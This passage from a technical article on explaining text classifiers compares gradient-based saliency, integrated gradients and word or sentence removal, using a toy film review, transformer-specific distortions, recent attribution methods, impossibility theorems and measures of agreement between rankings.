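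### What goes wrong in transformers

The two copies of "dull" have zero gradients because the score is saturated, meaning it is flat around the actual text, although removing both copies would lower it. Bastings and Filippova note that gradients can approach zero in a well-fitted network. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by also sampling the slope nearer the baseline, before the score levels off.

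The opposite problem is a slope that is steep even though the score barely changes. Adding 0.01·sin(1000t) to a score, where t is one number in an embedding, changes the score by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. Real networks have many small irregularities, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes plain gradient maps as often too noisy to pinpoint the relevant input. Ancona and colleagues found that, on an image classifier, gradient-based scores varied more between neighbouring points than occlusion scores did.

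SmoothGrad reduces such noise by adding random numbers to the embeddings many times and averaging the gradients. In the toy, random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 leave the slope for both copies of "dull" at practically zero. A standard deviation of 0.5 sometimes pushes the text below the cap and gives each copy a slope of about 0.16. But with random numbers this large, the gradient describes a version of the classifier smoothed over a wide neighbourhood of the text, and its scores need not add up to the original score.

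Transformers add problems of their own, starting with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard spread. Doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the effect on gradient × input:

total at the layer's input = ε/(ε + variance) × total at its output

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total survives. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. BERT normalises each token separately, right after adding the position vector, so gradient × input computed on the unnormalised sum would be close to zero for every token. Using the vectors just after that first normalisation avoids this trap.

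Attention is the other source of distortion. An attention layer gives each position a set of weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix information from other positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate the problem with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. The layer's output is 1. Suppress either of the first two positions and its weight moves to the other, so the output is still 1. It changes only if both go. The network computes its weights from raw attention scores a_j, and the slope of the output z for one such score is

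∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

where s_j is the weight on position j and g_j is the slope of z for that weight. If all the positions with sizeable weights hold similar information, the differences are close to zero and so is the slope. This is the "dull" problem again, inside the network. Edin and colleagues found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

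They also found that gradient × input double counts wherever a transformer multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, an input of 3 with weights 4 and 5 gives (3 × 4) × (3 × 5) = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient × input predicts a drop of 360. "Not good" gets 6 points instead of 3 for the same reason.

### Repairs and recent variants

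Ali and colleagues proposed a repair that treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants during the backward pass, then computes gradient × input as usual. In code, this takes a few "detach" calls, which stop gradients from flowing through a quantity. To test it, they replaced every word with an "unknown" token and restored the words from most to least relevant, recording the probability of the correct class. On short film-review sentences, that probability, averaged over the restoration, was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for plain gradient × input and 0.908 for the repaired version. The normalisation repair alone reached 0.907, nearly all of the improvement over plain gradient × input. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) adds a similar rule for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that also stops scores from adding up.

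Edin and colleagues point out that treating attention weights as constant leaves a word's role in directing attention out of the explanation. Their own method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), still passes gradients through the attention weights. It flattens the weights during the backward pass so that fewer gradients vanish, holds the normalisation divisor constant and halves the gradient at products. Halving would give "not" and "good" 1.5 each in the toy example, as integrated gradients does.

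GIM was tested on six classification datasets, using seven language models with one to nine billion parameters. One measure was comprehensiveness, or how much the prediction weakens when the top-ranked words are removed. AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to attention, had no implementation for Gemma. These are some of the results for film reviews, where higher is better.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
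|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| GIM | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Integrated gradients tied for first place on one model but was useless on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, where it scored 0.03 or less on five of the six datasets. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language models, found it more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad. The method's theoretical advantages evidently don't guarantee good results on a given model.

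GIM's lead over AttnLRP is small, and its most novel part, the flattened attention, seems to matter least. On a yes-or-no question-answering dataset with Llama-3.2 1B, GIM scored 0.69. It scored 0.36 without the constant divisor, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.68 without the flattened attention. Edin and colleagues chose the amount of flattening on two of the six datasets, which may have helped GIM a little on those two. They left out removal-based methods because of the compute required, so we can't tell from the table whether any of these methods beats region removal.

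Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, combines the gradient at each attention layer's output with the information and attention weight of each input token. It sets negative results to zero, so it could not show that "cheap" counts against the prediction. In their main test, Huang and Chan blanked words at random, with high-scoring words more likely to be blanked, and adjusted every method's scores so that the expected number of blanked words was equal. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both main models, but its lead was much smaller on the second. On the first it scored 0.919, compared with 0.887 for the runner-up and 0.779 for random scores. On the second, the figures were 0.520, 0.517 and 0.499. In a companion test that kept the high-scoring words instead, no method was clearly best. Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random scores only when the adjusted scores averaged more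 than about a half, and they don't know why.

For BERT-type classifiers, *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) replaces the zero baseline with real text. It takes the network's internal activations for the input, subtracts those for a training text whose predicted probability for the class is near zero, and multiplies the difference by the gradient. It then scales the result by attention weights and sums over all layers. In "It is very slow", Contrast-CAT ranks "slow" highest, while an earlier method that used the activations without subtraction missed it. Averaged over four datasets, Contrast-CAT's score on a standard word-removal test was 1.30 times that of the next-best method.

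That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Contrast-CAT compares the input with 30 reference texts per class, runs a deletion test on each resulting map and keeps only the maps that do best. The final evaluation then uses much the same kind of test. The main comparison also omits plain gradient × input and integrated gradients, so it doesn't show how much the reference texts improve on these simpler methods.

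*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives as well as slopes. These measure how one word's slope changes as another word changes. In the toy example, the second derivative for the presences of "not" and "good" is 3, which identifies them as a pair. For the two copies of "dull" it is 0, because the score is flat in every direction around them and no derivative taken at the full text can capture the effect of removing both.

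## Why the two methods agree or differ

A gradient taken at the full text describes how the classifier responds to small changes in that text, but removing a word is a large change, so the two methods can differ. They are still closely related. If the word is removed gradually, in many small steps, the score changes computed from the gradient at each step add up to the drop that region removal measures.

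### Removal as an average of gradients

Pick one word, i, and let its presence α vary from 0 to 1 while every other word stays in the text in full. Call the resulting score h(α). Then h(1) is the score for the full text, h(0) is the score with the word's embedding set to zero, and the difference is the drop. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that difference equals the average slope of h between 0 and 1:

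drop(i) = h(1) − h(0) = ∫₀¹ h′(α) dα = e_i · ∫₀¹ g_i(α) dα

Here e_i is the word's embedding and g_i(α) is its gradient when the embedding has shrunk to α·e_i. Ancona and colleagues derived this identity for a single input number. It also holds for a whole embedding because all its numbers shrink by the same factor. A word's removal score is therefore the dot product of its embedding and its average gradient.

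Gradient × input skips the averaging and uses only h′(1), the slope at the end point. The two are equal if h is a straight line. If h is a smooth curve, integration by parts gives the gap between them:

gradient × input − drop = ∫₀¹ α · h″(α) dα

The second derivative h″ measures how the curve bends. If the score levels off as the word approaches full presence, gradient × input underestimates the drop, and if the score steepens, it overestimates it. The score steepens in the product that Edin and colleagues used to illustrate double counting. Both factors scale with α, so the product is proportional to α², and its slope at α = 1 is twice the drop.

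Integrated gradients also averages slopes, but along a different path. In the toy review, the slope for "not" is 3·z(good), so it depends on how much of "good" is present. Gradient × input uses the slope where both words are fully present and gets 3. Removing "not" leaves "good" at 1, so the slope is 3 all the way. Integrated gradients increases both words together from 0 to 1, so the slope rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5.

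The route matters more for some networks than for others. On one digit-recognition network, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient × input matched single-pixel removal better than the other gradient-based methods did. They took this as a sign that the slope at the end point was close to the average slope.

### When the scores must match

A linear score is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Its slope with respect to each input is the same everywhere, so it doesn't matter where one measures it or which path one averages it over. Gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and removal to zero therefore all give weight times input.

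Some text classifiers come close to this. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network on IMDB film reviews and found that all their methods gave nearly the same scores, as if each word contributed independently of its context. They also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that multiplies internal signals together. It was equally accurate (87.3%), but the methods no longer all agreed. So we can't tell from accuracy alone whether explanations of a classifier will conflict.

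Linearity is more than integrated gradients and removal need. They agree on every region if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per region:

S(x) = c + F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + …

where c is a constant, x_r stands for all the embeddings in region r, and each F_r can be as non-linear as one likes. The proof takes three steps.

1. Replacing region r with its baseline b_r changes only F_r, so the drop is F_r(x_r) − F_r(b_r).
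2. The other functions don't contain the words in region r, so the slope of S for any of those words is the slope of F_r. Integrated gradients therefore gives them the same scores for S as it would for F_r alone.
3. By completeness, the integrated gradients of F_r add up to F_r(x_r) − F_r(b_r), which is the drop.

Both methods must use the same baseline, and F_r must be differentiable almost everywhere along the path, so a corner like the one in min(1, …) is allowed.

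The toy review meets this condition when each region is a sentence. The functions are 3·z(not)·z(good) for the first sentence, 2·min(1, z(dull 1) + z(dull 2)) for the second, and −z(cheap) plus the "ticket" term for the last. Removal and integrated gradients therefore both gave these sentences scores of 3, 2 and −1. Gradient × input gave different scores because two of the functions are not linear.

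The condition fails when each region is a single word, because one term in the classifier's score depends on both "not" and "good" and can't be written as a sum of one-word functions. The two methods therefore score these words differently, even though the classifier is the same.

Ancona and colleagues state more strictly that these methods correctly predict the effect of removing every group of features only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that any non-linear score contains two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. The score x₁² + x₂ is a counterexample. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, removing either feature lowers the score by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. Removal and integrated gradients predict these effects correctly, and only gradient × input fails, because it attributes 2 to x₁ instead of 1.

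A transformer won't meet the region condition exactly, since attention lets each sentence affect how the network processes the others. Comparing the sum of the drops with S(x) − S(b) shows how far it fails, without computing gradients. Integrated gradients always add up to S(x) − S(b), and under the region condition the drops do too, so any excess or shortfall in the drops comes from interaction between regions. For single words in the toy review, the excess is only 1, because an extra 3 for "not good" is partly offset by a missing 2 for "dull". Since errors can cancel in this way, a matching total is weak evidence that the regions don't interact.

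No list of word scores can describe every interaction between words. Nine words have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, each with its own score, and an explanation has only nine numbers to summarise them. Single-word removal gives the exact effect of removing any one word, and integrated gradients gives the exact total effect of removing all of them. Neither is guaranteed to be right for groups of intermediate size. In every experiment by Ancona and colleagues, the sum of the single-feature drops predicted the effect of removing a group less accurately as the group grew.

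### Causes in the classifier

Each case below isolates one feature of the classifier that can make the scores differ. All use a baseline of zeros. For a region of more than one word, the gradient length is the length of the words' concatenated gradient vectors, and the gradient × input and integrated gradients scores are summed over the words.

| Case | Gradient length | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Drop when removed |
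|---|---|---|---|---|
| x in min(1, 2x), at x = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One "dull" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both copies of "dull" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Not" | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "Not good" | 4.24 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| "Ticket" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Saturation is the simplest cause of disagreement because it can occur with only one feature. For example, the score min(1, 2x) rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays flat. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, but removing the feature (setting x to 0) lowers the score by 1. Integrated gradients must agree with removal here because, with only one feature, both measure the full change in score between the input and the baseline.

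*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a smoother example, which is probably closer to what happens in a trained network. The survey uses the score 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the slope is about 0.034 and removal lowers the score by 0.993. Gradient × input would still rank this feature, but misleadingly, below one that contributed just 0.05 linearly.

When words are redundant, gradients and removal can agree and both be misleading, as they are for one copy of "dull". Integrated gradients gives each copy some credit, but with n copies under the same cap, each copy's share is only 2/n. If a long review repeats a complaint ten times, integrated gradients may therefore not rank any single word of the complaint near the top.

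Removal and the gradient do disagree when the two copies are only partly redundant. Raising the cap to 1.5 changes the term to 2·min(1.5, z(dull 1) + z(dull 2)), which is worth 3 points with both copies present. Removing one copy leaves 2 points, a drop of 1. The gradient is still zero because the presences sum to 2, which is above the cap. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 points to each copy.

Ancona and colleagues describe what looks like redundancy in a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high attributions to the blank area in the middle, and single-pixel removal did not. When they removed pixels in the order each method ranked them, the network's score at first changed faster with the removal ranking, but after about twenty pixels it changed more with the integrated gradients ranking. Their explanation is that no single blank pixel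 matters much while the others remain, but removing several together lowers the score.

Conjunction has the opposite effect, because each word gets credit for the whole group's contribution. If a classifier treated "not very good" as a three-way product worth 3 points, removing the phrase would lower the score by 3, but the phrase's gradient × input would be 9. For a product of m words worth k points, the two values would be k and m·k. Integrated gradients differs from the other two methods when the unit is "not" alone, while gradient × input differs when the unit is the whole phrase.

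"Ticket" shows sensitivity without contribution. The same could happen in a real network, because in many dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given line. The typical cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is about 1/√d, or 0.036 for the standard version of BERT, which uses 768 numbers per token. If gradients pointed in random directions relative to the embeddings, gradient × input would typically be around 4% of the gradient length times the embedding length. Gradients in trained networks aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a word's gradient length may have little to do with its drop.

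### Causes in the set-up

The remaining causes are choices made by the person running the comparison. One is explaining the probability instead of the logit. The next table shows removal and integrated gradients results on the toy review for both the logit and the probability, with the logit for "positive" fixed at 0.

| Sentence | Logit, drop | Logit, integrated gradients | Probability, drop | Probability, integrated gradients |
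|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not good. | 3 | 3 | 0.251 | 0.222 |
| Dull script, dull ending. | 2 | 2 | 0.101 | 0.379 |
| Ticket was cheap. | −1 | −1 | −0.011 | −0.119 |

The two methods agree exactly when they explain the logit. When both explain the probability, removal ranks "Not good" highest, while integrated gradients ranks "Dull script, dull ending" highest. They differ because the softmax makes each sentence's effect on the probability depend on the points the other sentences have already added.

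Removal starts from the full review at 98.2%, where the probability is nearly flat, while integrated gradients starts from an empty review at 50%, where the probability rises steeply. The "dull" sentence's entire score accumulates in the first half of that path, but three quarters of the score for "Not good" accumulates in the second half, after most of the rise. Using the logit for both methods avoids this problem. If one method explains the logit and the other the probability, their scores are also in different units.

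Baselines can also differ without anyone noticing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the score x₁·x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1 to show how much this can change the attributions. If both features are 0 in the baseline, integrated gradients gives each of them ½. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 in the baseline, it gives all the credit to x₂, because only x₂ changes. Both attributions are correct for the baseline used.

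A similar case is the unsuitable mask token from the previous section, which gave "ticket" an integrated gradient of −1. Replacing "ticket" with zeros leaves the score at 4, a drop of 0, so the methods seem to disagree. Replacing it with the mask token raises the score to 5, a drop of −1, so the methods agree.

Deletion is harder to match because it leaves no vector that integrated gradients could use as a starting point. Anyone who prefers deletion can also run removal a second time, using the baseline vectors. The difference between the two sets of drops then shows how much of a disagreement comes from the removal operator.

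Differences in units and signs are easier to check. A ranking of three-word windows isn't directly comparable to a ranking of single words, and as we saw with "not good", splitting a phrase can create a disagreement. Signs matter too. The word "cheap" ranks last of the nine words by signed drop but fourth by gradient length, and ranking by absolute drop moves it up to third. Comparing signed drops with gradient lengths would count all strong evidence against the prediction as disagreement.

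### When a disagreement is informative

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices: the definition of an absent feature, the baseline, the path, and the way of perturbing the input. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects differences in those choices.

The rule works well for baselines. If a zero vector and a mask token give "ticket" different scores, we learn only that the classifier treats the two placeholders differently.

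The rule is too strict for paths. Integrated gradients gives "not" a score of 1.5 and removal gives it 3, although the two methods use the same logit, baseline and unit and differ only in path. If the logit were a sum of one-word functions, the two scores would have to be equal, by the proof above. Their disagreement therefore proves that "not" interacts with other words in the classifier.

If a disagreement between the two methods counted as informative only when both used the same path, no disagreement would count. The average-gradient identity shows that averaging the gradients along removal's path gives the drop that removal measures, so the methods would differ only through numerical error.

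The direction of the difference also shows how a word interacts with the others. Removal averages the word's slope with all the other words fully present, while integrated gradients averages it as the other words fade in from the baseline. If the drop is larger than the integrated gradients score, the word adds more on average when the others are fully present, as "not" does. If it is smaller, the word adds less, as each "dull" does. Comparing the drop with gradient × input for a single word instead shows whether the score changes nonlinearly as that word alone fades out.

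The same survey sets a looser standard in a short protocol for investigating disagreements. The researcher first confirms that both methods explain the same score over the same units, compares their baselines and definitions of absence, and measures each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. The researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if these match. This protocol is the better guide for this pair of methods because it doesn't require a shared path, but it should also require comparing signed scores with signed scores.

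Even when the two methods are well matched, a disagreement between them is limited evidence. It shows that a word interacts with something, but not what it interacts with. In practice, it may also reflect how the classifier responds to half-faded embeddings, which no real text contains. That response is part of the classifier's behaviour, but perhaps not the part anyone wanted to explain.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

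Several theorems limit what attribution scores can reveal, and some authors cite them as proof that methods must disagree. The best known, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), applies to any method that is complete and linear. Completeness means the same here as for integrated gradients. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

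The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around its actual value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes under study. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the actual input with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement.

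Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near the input, such as whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no decision rule can beat random guessing across all the models in the class. For any rule, the guaranteed probability of being right when the score rises and the guaranteed probability of being right when it falls add up to at most 1, which a coin flip achieves without using the attribution.

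An example with one feature shows why. Let the feature x be 1 and its baseline 0. One model's score is f(x) = x. Another model's score rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both scores increase by 1 overall, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But at x = 1 the first score is rising and the second is falling, so the attribution can't be used to determine the direction of change there. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the class includes models that ignore all but one of them.

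Region removal isn't complete in general, as the toy's word drops show, so the theorem doesn't formally apply to it. The example still applies, because removing the feature lowers both scores by 1, and this drop gives no more information about the slope than integrated gradients does. The gradient gives the slopes directly, as 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether a small enough change in a feature will noticeably move the score.

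The gradient has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a feature's contribution. A score that is always 1 and the score min(1, 2x) both have a slope of zero at x = 1, but removing the feature lowers only the second. The theorem supports the distinction between sensitivity and contribution by proving that measures of contribution can fail completely as measures of local sensitivity.

The theorem concerns what one method's scores reveal about the model's local behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the two methods must disagree. Removal and integrated gradients agree exactly whenever the score is additive over regions. The theorem also doesn't cast doubt on a measured drop. If the score falls by 3 without a sentence, that is the effect of removing it, at least for the chosen removal operator. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated model runs, which are guaranteed to work but can take a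 lot of computation. For example, if changing ten features by 5% can move a score by more than 1%, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a chance of over 90% of detecting it, provided the model's slope never exceeds 1.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, so the methods may be more reliable on a particular trained network. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that we can't count on this, though they tested five tabular and three image datasets and no text. On almost all of the datasets, integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing at predicting the effect of small changes. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

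Two of the later works misdescribe this theorem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, and that disagreement is therefore mathematically unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem is about methods that have both properties, such as integrated gradients.

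Caraker and colleagues prove a different result, about retraining. Suppose two features are strongly correlated, as "dull" and "boring" might be in film reviews. Two training runs with different random seeds may produce equally accurate classifiers, one relying mostly on "dull" and the other on "boring". If a ranking puts one word above the other and stays the same for both classifiers, it must be wrong for one of the classifiers. So no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every feature without ties). Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importance scores over many retrained models and reporting ties where the order keeps changing. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

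That theorem concerns a feature's overall importance across several trained models, so it can't explain why removal and gradient saliency disagree when both are run on one text and one set of trained weights. Retraining the classifier may still change both rankings, so even a word that both methods rank at the top may be there because of the random seed.

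## Measuring agreement between the two rankings

Two rankings of the same text rarely match exactly, so comparing them requires a measure of their agreement and an estimate of the agreement expected by chance. Published figures for average agreement between pairs of explanation methods range from nearly perfect to no better than chance. This variation comes partly from the methods and partly from the network, the measure of agreement and the number of top-ranked items compared.

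### The procedure

1. Match the score, text units, baseline and signs. Gradient lengths have no sign, so compare them with the sizes of the drops.
2. Choose k, the number of top items to compare, before looking at the results.
3. Compute the overlap between the two top-k lists, or a correlation between the full lists.
4. Work out what the same measure would give for unrelated rankings.
5. Repeat this on many texts and average both numbers.

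The choice of k should reflect how people will use the explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, who typically looked at the top five to ten features. Five to ten words would be most of a short sentence, so setting k to a fixed share of the text's length is often more sensible. It also helps to avoid a k that separates words with tied scores. Removing one word at a time from the toy review gives "not" and "good" scores of 3 each and the next six words scores of 0, so the top two are clear but any choice of a third would be arbitrary.

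The overlap expected by chance is easy to calculate for top-k lists. If two methods each pick k of n items at random, they share k²/n items on average, which is a fraction k/n of each list. This fraction is 0.16 for 4 words out of 25 and 0.67 for 2 sentences out of 3. For more complicated measures, one can estimate chance agreement by shuffling one method's scores among the words many times and recomputing the measure each time.

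### What each measure hides

Let A and B be the two top-k lists. The two simplest measures are

top-k overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where |A ∩ B| is the number of items on both lists and |A ∪ B| is the number on at least one. If two lists of four share two items, the top-k overlap is 2/4 and the Jaccard overlap is 2/6. Neither measure takes account of order within the lists or of anything below the cut-off. A near miss, such as picking the word next to the other method's choice, counts as a complete miss.

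Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, use a measure called agreement@k, which works for any number of methods. Each word gets a relevance r(w), the share of methods that put it in their top k. The agreement is the average relevance of all the words that at least one method chose:

agreement@k = Σ r(w) / (number of words with r(w) > 0)

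With two methods, a word on both lists has a relevance of 1 and a word on only one has 0.5. Agreement@k therefore equals (1 + Jaccard)/2, so it can't fall below 0.5 even if the lists have no words in common. For example, an agreement of 0.61 corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of only 0.22.

Rank correlation compares the full lists. Kendall's τ takes every pair of items, counts the pairs that both methods put in the same order, subtracts those in opposite orders and divides by the number of pairs. Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. Both run from −1 to 1 and average 0 for unrelated rankings. Both coefficients also give the words at the bottom as much weight as those at the top, which Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, consider a serious flaw. They imagine two methods explaining "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is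 great". Both methods give "great" by far the highest score, but one scores the remaining six words from 0.01 up to 0.06 and the other scores them from 0.06 down to 0.01. Of the 21 pairs of words, 15 are in opposite orders and 6 in the same order, so τ is −0.43, even though the Pearson correlation of the raw scores is 0.99.

Jukić and colleagues therefore recommend Pearson's coefficient. Its weakness is that one large score can produce a nearly perfect correlation, as in the example, where the two methods agree only about "great".

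They also point out that Pearson's coefficient was consistently higher than τ in their experiments, but this is weaker support than it seems because the two coefficients have different scales. On one dataset, Pearson's coefficient averaged 0.31 and τ averaged 0.18. For bell-shaped data with a Pearson correlation of 0.31, τ is about 0.20 even without any trouble at the bottom of the ranking.

The toy review shows how much the choice of measure and gradient method matters. Removing each of its three sentences in turn gives drops of 3, 2 and −1, so sentences 1 and 2 are the top two whether we rank by signed or absolute values. Summing the gradient lengths in each sentence gives 6, 0 and 6, so sentences 1 and 3 tie, and only sentence 1 is in the top two under both methods. Summing gradient × input by sentence gives 6, 0 and −1.

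| Measure | Removal and gradient length | Removal and gradient × input | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.33 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Agreement@2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Spearman | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

For a text with three sentences, 0.67 is the lowest possible agreement@2, because any two pairs of sentences must share at least one sentence.

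Gradient × input ranks the sentences in the same order as removal, and four of the five measures show perfect agreement. The fifth, Pearson's coefficient, is 0.78, which also suggests good agreement. But gradient × input gives the "dull" sentence a score of 0, while removing that sentence halves the classifier's score. The sentence stays in second place only because the third has a negative score. The surest way to notice this problem is to look up the score of each top region from one list in the other.

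### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists said two methods disagreed if their top features differed, if the order of those features differed, or if they gave a feature opposite signs. Sixteen also cared about the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score for a loan. All but one of the 25 thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

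Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Two are top-k overlap and Spearman's coefficient. Rank agreement counts only items that are in the same position on both lists, sign agreement counts only items with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of item pairs that are in the same order on both lists.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" includes a text experiment with an LSTM that sorts news sentences into four topics with 90.67% accuracy. The experiment explained 7,600 predictions with four gradient methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, and compared each method's top 11 features (k = 11, a quarter of the average sentence length). For most pairs of methods, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1, which the paper describes as disagreement on over 90% of the top features.

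Low rank agreement can overstate how much two methods disagree. Suppose each method lists its top 11 words, and the second list puts a new word first but otherwise keeps the first list's order. Every shared word is one place lower in the second list, so rank agreement is 0, although the lists share 10 of their 11 words. Two random rankings of 44 words would have a rank agreement of about 0.02, so values just under 0.1 can be well above chance. Krishna and colleagues don't report chance levels.

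The other measures showed more agreement. Plain gradients and gradient × input had a top-11 overlap of 0.61, compared with 0.25 by chance. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. In general, the gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

A second study asked 25 people, some of them from universities, to compare pairs of explanations for a network that predicts whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient × input only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were essentially that one explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors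 plausible explanations, and a method's reputation is weak evidence of how it performs on a particular network. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about daily work, from a group of 14 people, described either a personal rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements.

### Words, phrases and the number of top items

Kamp and colleagues looked for linguistic patterns in the disagreement. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they explained its predictions on 9,842 sentence pairs. They compared six methods: plain gradients, gradients averaged along the integrated gradients path, each of these multiplied by the input, LIME, and Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing words in nested groups. Neither LIME nor Partition SHAP is plain occlusion, so the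 study doesn't directly compare the two methods described in earlier sections.

In one 13-token example about shipyard workers, no two methods had the same top four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens were in at least one method's top four. But most methods selected some part of the phrases "are standing" and "are unloading", so Kamp and colleagues also measured agreement on phrases. They used a parser to divide the texts, which averaged 24.4 tokens, into an average of 15.3 short phrases each, and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected token.

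Measured agreement can depend on whether words or phrases are compared, as determiner-noun phrases such as "the ships" show. Kamp and colleagues looked at phrases that plain gradients, gradient × input, LIME and Partition SHAP had all chosen. The plain gradient chose the noun in 1,951 of these phrases, and gradient × input chose the determiner in 899 of those. Each method usually picked only one of the two words, so a comparison by word would often count disagreement where a comparison by phrase always counts agreement. The more lenient phrase comparison suits "the ships" better than "not good", where it matters a great deal which word a method picks.

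The methods also differed in the kinds of tokens they ranked highest. For gradient × input and the two versions of integrated gradients, roughly 10% of the top four tokens were punctuation. Plain gradients, LIME, Partition SHAP and human annotators selected punctuation less often and nouns more often. Of 36 statistical comparisons between the two groups, 25 showed a significant difference, while none of the comparisons within a group did.

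Surprisingly, plain gradients belong with LIME and Partition SHAP. One would expect gradient × input to be closer to these removal-based methods because, unlike the length of a gradient, it estimates a word's contribution. Layer normalisation may be responsible, since it distorts gradient × input in BERT-type networks, but Kamp and colleagues did not test this. Their earlier paper, *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), had already found that LIME and Partition SHAP agreed best, and that every pair involving gradient × input or integrated gradients without the multiplication was in the lowest-agreement group. That contradicts the pattern in Krishna and colleagues' LSTM, where the gradient methods agreed well with one another.

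Kamp and colleagues also tried letting k vary from text to text. Their adaptive rule selects a token if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and the text's average. The first condition picks one peak from each cluster of high scores, so the selection covers several parts of the text.

With the adaptive rule, the average agreement between pairs of methods was 0.61 on words and 0.69 on phrases. Kamp and colleagues compare these figures with chance levels of 0.54 and 0.57 and conclude that the methods agree better on phrases. However, they calculated those chance levels for a fixed k of 4, while the adaptive rule selected an average of 4.5 to 7.3 tokens, depending on the method. Selecting more tokens increases chance agreement, especially on phrases, because a phrase counts as selected if even one of its tokens is selected.

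For a fairer comparison in the same paper, Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's scores within each text, applied the adaptive rule and measured agreement between the original and shuffled versions. This chance agreement was 0.56 to 0.60 on words and 0.64 to 0.69 on phrases, with averages of 0.58 and 0.66 over the six methods. Actual agreement was only about 0.03 above chance in both cases, so the advantage of phrases disappeared.

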